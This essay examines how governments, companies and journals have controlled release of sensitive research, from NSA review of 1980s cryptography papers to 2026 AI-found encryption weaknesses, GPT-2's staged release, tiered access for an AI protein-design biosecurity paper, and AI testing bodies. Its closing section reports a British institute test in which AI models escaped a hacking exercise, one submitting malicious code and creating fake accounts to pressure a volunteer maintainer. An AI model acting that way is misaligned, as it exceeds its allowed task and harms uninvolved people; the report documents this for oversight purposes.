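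In 1978 the government used a stronger legal tool, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and the government issued an order that made it a crime to discuss his invention. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

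In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the arms export rules violated the First Amendment where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately. That left the NSA with little legal power over a mathematician who did not want a patent.

Funding was another possible source of control. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of mathematics and computer science, told Leonard Adleman, one of the three MIT inventors of RSA encryption, that the NSA wanted to fund part of his next project. Adleman objected because he feared the agency would then have a say in what he could publish.

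### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted an agreement with the universities. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Baum co-chaired the group. Its members included Hellman, Davida and others from the main mathematics and computing societies, along with the NSA's general counsel.

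The group rejected a compulsory system and, in February 1981, proposed a voluntary one. The NSA would invite authors to send it cryptography manuscripts before publication. If it thought a paper would harm national security, it would ask the author to change or withhold it, and would explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could take the case to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee would only make a recommendation, and authors and journals could publish whatever they liked.

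This was close to the advisory role that the NSABB later had in biology, but the NSA had a direct interest in the outcome. A codebreaking agency gains when foreign governments keep using codes it can break, whereas the NSABB's members had no use for a more contagious virus. The appeals committee, with its majority of outsiders, was a sensible response to this conflict of interest.

Only Davida dissented. He argued that civilians needed strong cryptography to protect the growing amount of personal and financial data stored in computers, and that restraints would weaken the research that provided it. He also thought the restraints would spread to neighboring parts of mathematics and computer science, since nobody can say exactly which ideas might be useful for codes. He believed the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of outside researchers, without trying to slow them down.

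### Why the voluntary review faded

Some researchers sent the NSA their papers during the 1980s, and the agency asked for changes to only a small share of them. That share is somewhat reassuring about censorship, but it is weaker evidence of whether the review protected secrets, because researchers who expected an objection could choose not to submit. It also leaves out people who avoided the subject altogether.

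In January 1982, Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a meeting of scientists that other fields with military uses should consider similar reviews. He warned that a public backlash over lost technology might otherwise lead to harsher laws. Scientists reacted badly, and neither biology nor most other fields adopted such reviews.

The arrangement in cryptography faded as the field grew. In 1981 the field was small enough for a few respected researchers to speak for most of it. Yearly conferences soon began in the United States and Europe, and more of the important work came from people abroad who had no reason to consult an American intelligence agency. An American who waited for the NSA's comments risked losing credit to a foreign rival who published first.

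The NSA could do little to suppress a paper once it had readers. For example, Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, designed new encryption methods at Xerox, and the company agreed to the NSA's request not to publish his paper. But the paper had already gone to outside reviewers, and in 1989 a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed such restrictions and posted it on the internet.

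By the 1990s the main argument was about encryption products. The government tried to control the use and export of encryption software and largely failed at that too.

### Weaknesses found by unreleased models

The second attempt began in private, and much of the story comes from anonymous sources. The most solid evidence is a joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI published on December 5, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that "in recent months" their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that they had promptly told the US government and had since consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

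*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which names no sources, reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

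"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was taking a key role in a new, voluntary government program for testing models, but Kosiba did not say which companies had joined. VandeHei went further and described "a secret regulatory regime" in which the administration had rejected or pulled back several models before release. No official has confirmed VandeHei's account on the record.

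Reuters gave the most specific dates for the pauses, in a report that Geo News reprinted as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. Google's work had come almost to a standstill in November.

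The evidence about OpenAI also includes a written source, an internal message from Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer. OpenAI has not published the message, but The Information reported on it on November 30. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen told staff to stop using OpenAI's models on mathematical problems that could undermine cryptography, and to keep any such work "need-to-know." OpenAI declined to comment. The message is good evidence that the company restricted the research, but it does not establish that the NSA was behind the restriction.

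The New York Times made that claim three days later, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the NSA had asked both companies to stop and to leave any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

According to all three stories, the NSA asked for a pause. The stories are less consistent about how the companies responded, and VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had complied. The reporters may have relied on some of the same sources, so the stories may not be independent confirmations. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause or a request for one in their joint statement.

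The pause, whatever it covered, did not keep all cryptography research from the public. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on a type of mathematics behind some newer encryption standards. It had first shown the results to the government and to a group of outside cryptographers, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences for today's security systems. For weaknesses in the cryptography that people rely on now, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI kept their methods secret.

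### A warning that left out the main facts

The government first told the public on December 2, when the NSA and two other federal offices responsible for cybersecurity announced in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." The offices did not say which cryptography. After consulting the companies, they had concluded that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat."

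In a separate advisory the same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. Changing the encryption later will not protect messages that have already been copied, so there is good reason to hurry even if nobody can yet exploit a weakness.

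Readers struggled to reconcile the urgent advice with the calm assessment. The NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used elsewhere. It did not say these methods were weak, and none of them currently has government approval for use on those networks. Matishak and Martin noted that it was also unclear whether the warning was related to the research Anthropic had published two days earlier.

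People guessed at the details that had not been disclosed. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, a collection of early reactions, Tsai (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and "Yes, it's a big deal," but said he could not give all the details yet. Within a day, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had published a list of the systems he thought were probably affected and those he thought were safe. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and said it posed no immediate threat.

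Rumors had already been spreading that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics with large implications for encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on cryptography, fell sharply, while the shares of security companies rose. A US official told them, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

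The joint statement of December 5 was partly meant to reassure people. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to Anthropic's published papers and were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

The government could have avoided much of the confusion by including these clarifications on December 2, since none of them would help an attacker much. Some confusion was unavoidable, because people who must replace their encryption need to know what to replace, and anyone who reads the instructions can infer where the problem is. In the ferret dispute, too, outsiders overestimated the danger while the data that could have corrected them was in an unpublished paper. But officials in that dispute could wait for a better explanation because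 nobody had to change anything in the meantime, whereas the 2026 announcement was meant to get thousands of organizations to act.

### Security clearances and a first look

On December 6 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules that would go well beyond a pause. According to its two sources, people in the AI industry might need US government security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work. Companies might have to limit how customers use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA might also require a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed codebreaking.

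The sources said the agency had shared the proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. One of the proposals overlaps with the companies' joint statement, in which they said they were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

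Two days later, the NSA publicly disputed the reports of a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial deserves some weight because it is on the record and the contrary claims are anonymous. But an agency could ask three companies to stop one kind of research without slowing AI as a whole. Chen's message and the companies' account of their consultations make it hard to believe that the government had no influence on the work.

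A first look would resemble the 1981 arrangement, in which the NSA also read results before publication. The clearance requirement would be a much bigger change. Americans with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign agreements, often binding for life, to submit related writing for government review. If the NSA's rules worked the same way, researchers would have to accept pre-publication review as a condition of doing the work. The government could then enforce a contract and would depend less on the broad claim over privately developed ideas that its lawyers rejected in 1978. Reuters noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

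In 1981 the NSA had to persuade scattered academics, any of whom could ignore it. In 2026 only a few companies have the most capable models, and each has reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. A request to three companies can therefore have a large effect without legal force.

The process is less open than it was in 1981. The Public Cryptography Study Group published its proposal with Davida's dissent and gave authors a committee to appeal to. Reporters learned of the 2026 proposals from people who were not supposed to discuss them, and nobody has described how a researcher could challenge the NSA's judgment.

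### The case for letting the government decide

On a podcast released on December 6, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue." He said that how companies conduct it and "who sees what when" is "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make." He described encryption as a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. Altman did not confirm that the NSA had asked for a pause, but his is the clearest statement on the record that the government has claimed a say in such research.

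A good argument supports his view. A weakness in widely used encryption affects banks, hospitals and armies that had no part in finding it, and replacing the encryption takes years. Under an executive order of June 2026, US agencies have until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for exchanging keys, and until 2035 to complete the transition. If a company published a working attack tomorrow, attackers could use it long before most defenders had replaced their encryption. A company also cannot judge the danger very well by itself, because it does not know which foreign governments have been storing encrypted traffic or what they hope to find in it, whereas the NSA may.

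VandeHei, who thought the NSA had handled the problem smartly, argued that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models for such dangers. Even people who distrust the NSA might find that hard to dispute. Its mathematicians could check a codebreaking result themselves, whereas the NSABB's members had to rely on flu researchers and intelligence officers to explain what they were judging.

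But the NSA would be judging findings that it could also use. If it learned of a weakness first, it could read foreign messages until others fixed the problem, so it would have a reason to delay disclosure. Its record is also a concern. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) recounts that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken cryptographic protections, in part by influencing a federal standard. The government later withdrew part of that standard.

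The agency did warn the public, and VandeHei reported that it did so sooner than the companies had expected. That counts against the suspicion that it meant to keep the weaknesses for itself. But this is only one case, and several companies already knew about the weaknesses before the warning. An agency would be more tempted to keep a weakness secret if no one else knew about it.

### What restrictions might cost

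Castro's article appeared on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He argues that stopping researchers from looking for weaknesses leaves the weaknesses in place and Americans more exposed to anyone else who finds them. He would keep research open and rely on responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. His best example is the Clipper chip, a device the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 that would have let the government decode private communications when authorized. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious flaw that the government's experts had either missed or accepted, and the administration eventually gave up on the plan.

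Responsible disclosure works best when one company can repair a product quickly. A weakness in shared mathematics is harder to handle, because everyone who uses the mathematics has to change, and telling them all is much the same as telling the public. Castro's main point still holds. The companies found these weaknesses because they were looking for them, and their findings sped up the move to new encryption.

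Anthropic and OpenAI said something similar in their statement, explaining that they test their models' codebreaking abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies are still keeping their methods secret, which is consistent with their statement because a company can continue its research while delaying publication. The first look is therefore easier to defend than the pause, because a pause stops the search for weaknesses and a first look need not.

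The pause has already frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers, according to Reuters' sources. One said that leading American companies were at a virtual standstill just as attention turned to weaknesses in older algorithms. The other said that some foreign cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose the right to read it. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, and most foreigners cannot get a US clearance. Under the proposed rules, the companies would have to seek exemptions or take those people off the research. Some might continue it in another country. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that leading companies and independent experts thought the controls would hurt national security.

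### Whether foreign laboratories will find the same results

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Anyone can find a mathematical weakness without the access that stealing a secret design requires.

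The history of cryptography supports him, though it also suggests that secrecy can last quite a while. British government mathematicians worked out the main ideas of the new cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret. The researchers at Stanford and MIT, who didn't know about this work, published equivalent ideas within about six years. IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking codes by 1974 and, after talking to the NSA, kept it secret. Two Israeli academics published the same technique in about 1990. In the meantime, IBM's own cipher, which its designers had strengthened against the attack, became a US standard.

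AI will probably shorten such delays. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. But the 90 days refers to the models' general capability, and a Chinese company with an equally good model would still have to apply it to the right problem and spend enough on computing. An American company can also keep improving its models while it pauses one line of research.

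Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that foreign researchers might find them too. However, the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and both are American firms with similar resources. Their announcements may speed up a foreign search, because researchers now know that there is something to find.

Even if Soghoian is right, a short delay can be useful when defenders have something to fix. Anthropic and OpenAI originally planned to take years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, which could be almost seven months after their statement, and few organizations are likely to be faster. If a foreign laboratory needs only three months to reproduce the research, secrecy will end before even these two companies have finished, though they intend to move their most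 critical systems earlier.

Theft could end the secrecy sooner. Limiting the work to a small team with restricted access would make theft harder, which is the best reason for that part of the NSA's reported request. But a thief could take only what the companies had already found, and the companies could protect those results while continuing to look for more.

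## Releases decided by authors and journals

The AI companies in the codebreaking dispute consulted the government about what to publish. In two other cases, the people who produced a risky result decided how to release it themselves, and officials only gave advice. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers worked with the journal *Science* to release a paper on AI-designed proteins. They set up the kind of controlled access that the US government had been unable to arrange for the ferret papers.

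### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, often well enough to pass for human writing. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, and published a paper about it, but held back the larger versions' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and adapt the model. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), the worry was that people would mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news.

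OpenAI called its plan a "staged release" and "an experiment in responsible disclosure," borrowing the second term from computer security. It released the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion, on November 5. In the meantime, it let a few outside research groups study the larger versions.

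Other groups built similar models while OpenAI waited. A team at the University of Washington made Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because it thought imitating an attacker would help it build defenses. The team published the code at once, but for several months it gave the largest version's weights only to researchers who emailed, and then it released those too. In August two master's students at Brown University published a replica of the full GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. The students wanted to show that a malicious person could do the same and that holding back part of the work was therefore futile.

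In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though one of its partner groups had shown in a test that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. This record doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. Smaller versions had been public all year and the Brown replica since August, so anyone who wanted to misuse such a model already could. OpenAI might also have missed some misuse, since it is hard to trace a fake review to the model that wrote it.

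*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes how many prominent researchers criticized the decision to withhold the model. Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding it was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he argued that they were dangerous and that researchers needed access to them for that reason. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

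Supporters mostly thought the field needed the discussion. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that if much more dangerous systems are coming soon, it makes sense to develop the rules before anyone needs them. They also warn that withholding can concentrate power in a few wealthy laboratories and give them an excuse to keep their advances to themselves.

The critics were right that the barrier would not last. Two students got past it in about six months. Gokaslan's comparison is weaker, because a software company can usually fix a flaw within weeks, but nobody could issue a fix for convincing fake text. For similar reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the practices of computer security suit AI research. The supporters' argument for preparing early looks better now than it did then.

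By 2026 the leading companies were withholding models much more often. Ostrovsky (2026), in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, reported that OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, on April 16 and offered it only to "qualified customers," at least at first. The same month, OpenAI withheld GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos. These companies rarely release the weights of their best models anyway, so they now restrict who can use a model on the companies' own computers. This is a stronger control than the one OpenAI tried in 2019, because the company can monitor customers and cut them off. Two students also could not easily rebuild such a model. But the company that sells the model also decides who qualifies, so the worry about concentrated power has become more serious.

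### The protein paper

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialized companies, which screen the orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that the screening software often missed them, and that updated software caught most of the rewritten versions.

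The researchers made none of these proteins, so they could not tell how many would have been harmful. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) ran a separate laboratory test with safe proteins, and concluded in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* that the design tools could not yet reliably keep a protein working while evading the screening. The immediate danger was therefore probably smaller than the screening results alone suggested, though the tools were improving.

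Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, discovered the problem in October 2023 while preparing for a workshop. A White House biosecurity official who had seen their draft told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this," according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Horvitz and Wittmann told DNA companies first. Wittmann recalled on Microsoft Research's podcast that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two. The team then spent months testing the fix on a wider range of proteins. In about July 2024 it shared the results with an industry group of more than 40 companies and other organizations, and that December it posted a preprint that left out many details.

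Deciding what else to publish took much longer than fixing the software, a year and a half to nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some of them said that nobody could build defenses without the details, and others said that nobody should ever share them. The team had little established practice to follow. A working paper from RAND, a research organization, notes that many institutions have no systematic way to decide whether to disclose such findings.

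The first manuscript the team sent to *Science* left out the sensitive details and explained why. The journal rejected it as too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech. The team designed its own way to share the withheld details and took it to a nonprofit, whereas in 2012 the journals had waited for the government to find one.

### How the controlled access works

The nonprofit is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization usually known as NTI, launched it in February 2024 as an independent body to be based in Geneva (NTI (2024) announced it at a security gathering in Munich). Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and a coauthor of the *Science* paper, described three tiers of withheld material on the podcast:

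- the rewritten protein sequences
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software caught
- the computer code the team used

For each tier, the authors asked how much easier publication would make an attacker's work, given that the design tools were already public. Alexanian thought the sequences alone might help "a bit," and the record of what got through might help "quite a bit." By asking this question, the authors also learned what they could safely release, and the final paper included a lot of information they had left out of the preprint.

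Anyone who wants the withheld material must give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms, as Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Alexanian said the process should approve most people. Someone at a recognizable institution with a reason for asking should have little trouble, and someone without an affiliation can explain why they have none. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply, which is more than the health department's anonymous reviewers offered, but the reply goes to the same organization that refused the request.

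The project's leaders gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and handling requests in perpetuity. They modeled it on a Stanford study of AI that is funded for as long as the university exists. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organization is to take over. When the risk subsides, the material can become public. Horvitz calls this "declassification," although no secrecy law is involved, and in describing it he does not specify who would decide or by what test. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another coauthor, noted that the design tools in the study were already two years old when the paper appeared, and he wanted someone to repeat the work every six months. Results that age this quickly may not need protection for long, so a fixed review date would help.

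The WBHM public radio report *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* calls IBBIS a third party, which is only partly right. One of its staff helped write the paper, and the project's leaders paid for the program. Other coauthors work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. None of them has an obvious reason to turn away honest applicants. But a scientist who suspected the fix worked less well than the authors reported would have to request the data from a coauthor's employer.

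The public doesn't know how many people have applied for access or how many IBBIS has approved. When the paper came out, Alexanian called the process a pilot and hoped that "a number of people" would get access, but neither she nor Horvitz gave figures. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is too strict, too lenient or inactive. IBBIS could publish the totals without revealing anything sensitive.

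The arrangement was still in use in July 2026, when Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) withheld the supplementary data for a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, and directed requests to IBBIS. The study came from largely the same team but appeared in a different journal. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was talking to other researchers about doing the same for their data.

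Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. Authors had withheld details before, as when researchers reported a new botulinum toxin in 2013 without publishing its genetic sequence. *Science* added a lasting way for other scientists to request the withheld details.

Two members of the board that reviewed the ferret papers welcomed the work. Arturo Casadevall told the radio reporter that he reacted favorably but wondered which vulnerabilities nobody had found yet. David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, called the work laudable but said it "leaves us dangling," because AI was moving so fast that he could not see how to get ahead of it.

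### What had changed since 2012

| What was missing in 2012 | The 2025 arrangement |
|---|---|
| An organization willing to run it | IBBIS agreed to |
| A way to decide who qualifies | A committee checks identity, affiliation and purpose |
| A way to stop recipients from sharing the details | Recipients sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Money | An endowment |
| Time | Nearly two years, with a fix already in use |
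| Protection from freedom-of-information requests | A private nonprofit holds the material, so the US law on federal records does not cover it |
| A way to send details abroad under export law | Unclear |
| The trust of countries that supply virus samples | Not needed, because the work used no samples |

In 2012, health laboratories still needed the withheld details to do their work. The biggest difference in 2025 was that the DNA companies, which needed the results most urgently, had the fix more than a year before the paper came out. Those who apply to IBBIS are therefore mostly researchers who want to check the work or build better screening. A slow answer or a mistaken refusal delays their work, but it does not leave a country unprepared for a pandemic.

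Sending the details abroad might require an export license, because most of the 72 proteins in the study were toxins that are subject to export controls or raise similar concerns. Horvitz and Alexanian did not discuss licenses when they described the arrangement. IBBIS could presumably sue someone who broke the non-disclosure agreement, but a lawsuit would not make the data secret again. A trusted insider like Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher, would probably pass the committee's checks.

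Withholding the material also hinders only some attackers. A skilled one could recreate much of it with public tools, and another might not need it after finding a DNA company that doesn't screen carefully. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) acknowledged that most screening was still voluntary and uneven. Controlled access is worthwhile here mainly because it inconveniences honest researchers so little.

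### When the sensitive part is one sentence

OpenAI and the protein team both withheld large files. OpenAI kept back its model's weights but published enough about its method for two students to build a replica. The protein team kept back sequences and code but published its central idea, which can be stated in one sentence: AI can disguise a dangerous protein from screening software.

With few changes, a system like the one at IBBIS could handle some AI results, such as a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave or a large collection of prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes something similar for AI tools in biology, with risk levels for the tools and checks on the users. It is less clear that such a system would work for code, because withholding code is much less of an obstacle to someone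 with an AI system that can write research software from a published description.

Tiered access does not work for an idea that fits in one sentence, such as a simple trick that turns off a model's safeguards. A public summary would either reveal the trick or tell readers almost nothing. Scientists would need to know roughly what they were applying for, and that hint might be enough for a capable researcher to work out the rest. Someone who had signed an agreement could hardly publish work that built on the trick without revealing it. If the trick leaked, it would be hard to prove who was responsible, because another person might have thought of it independently.

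Horvitz and his colleagues on the protein team kept their own one-sentence idea within a small group for about ten months, gave the companies time to update their software, and only then told the wider industry and the public. The tiered access system came later, so it did not help keep the idea secret. The delay worked because a fix existed and a few companies could apply it.

AI researchers could do the same with a trick that works on a handful of commercial chatbots, since the companies that run them can change them centrally. This would be much less useful for models whose weights are already public. Their developers can release a safer version, but the trick will keep working on copies already downloaded, which they cannot recall.

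## Government AI safety bodies and their own findings

OpenAI and the protein team decided how to release their own risky results. A government that ran an alignment program would also be judging its own results, some of which might embarrass its officials or hurt companies it wanted to help. The closest existing examples are the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, which mostly stopped publishing in 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which published two detailed accounts that year of an accident in its own testing.

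### How the American center went quiet

The center began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies let it test their models before release.

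In May 2026 the Commerce Department posted a web page announcing that Microsoft, Google and xAI would submit new models for security testing. It soon took the page down, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, described its main provisions in a June 26 letter to two White House officials (Budd 2026). The order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. It let the director of the NSA decide when to share these assessments with AI developers and researchers. The NSA later considered demanding a first look at codebreaking results.

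A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The Journal named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. It also linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

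The center did publish some reports after that. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated July 8. Later that month the center and the British institute jointly released an assessment of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By November 8 the center had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

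Members of both parties questioned the halt. Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. On August 13 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, gave the commerce secretary until September 1 to justify the blocked reports and the deleted web page (Khanna, 2026).

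Khanna also asked about a narrower omission, citing press reports that the center's latest evaluations left out findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. In its AI plan, the administration had told the center to publish such findings "as appropriate."

### The move toward the White House

The center also lost two directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job in April after four days. Khanna wrote that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

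On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The turnover is well established, but the evidence for the reporting line and the June instruction comes from anonymous sources.

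Supporters of a closer relationship told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument because the center gets only $10 million a year. A warning about a dangerous model is also more useful if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it. Critics feared that political officials would change or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan experts to make such decisions.

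Both sides could be right, since the center could gain influence inside the government while losing the freedom to publish. But the supporters' argument only justifies giving the White House the findings early, not letting it control whether anyone else sees them.

An informal arrangement also makes it harder to learn who stopped a report. Congress can question an official who has formal power to withhold reports, but an informal request may leave no record. Existing records can also be hard to get. Cairncross's office declined to release key documents about the government's voluntary testing program, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

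### Whether danger explains the American halt

Some of the center's findings were probably dangerous. A detailed account of how a model helps with hacking could guide an attacker. A pause of a few weeks while agencies agreed on rules would have been reasonable.

That does not explain a halt lasting months, since the center could have published general conclusions without the details, as the NSABB proposed for the ferret papers. The center did something similar for Kimi K3 in July. The joint assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The two bodies published this finding when the Chinese developer was about to let anyone download the model.

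Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models because anyone can download and test them, so a government report about them reveals less than a report on an unreleased American model. Officials may also have been more comfortable publishing criticism of a foreign competitor. The July reports fit both explanations.

The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason for leaving out the propaganda findings, because they gain little from learning that a chatbot repeats party slogans. The center may have lacked staff for that work, or officials may have wanted to avoid irritating the Chinese government. Khanna asked a good question, but his letter does not show which explanation is right.

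There is little direct evidence that the technology industry wanted the reports stopped. OpenAI publicly asked the government to strengthen the center shortly before the halt became known, though a company could want the center better funded and still not want its results published.

A power struggle within the government seems more likely. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials thought the June order assigned work the center was already doing to a new group. The newspaper described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, and Cairncross was reportedly among those who then stopped the center's reports. This explanation also depends on anonymous sources, but it doesn't require anyone to have hidden a particular embarrassing result, since officials may only have wanted to decide who speaks for the government about AI.

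### The British institute's accident

The British institute also had an embarrassing result that summer, from a hacking exercise its researchers ran 122 times with seven AI models. In ten runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

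Staff discovered the problem on July 28, three days after it began. Within a week the institute had published a 35-page technical report that Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* called "admirably thorough." The institute admitted several mistakes in a shorter public account, UK AISI's *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given the models open internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran, and some of the tasks were set up incorrectly. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, about the problem and helped remove what the models had left there.

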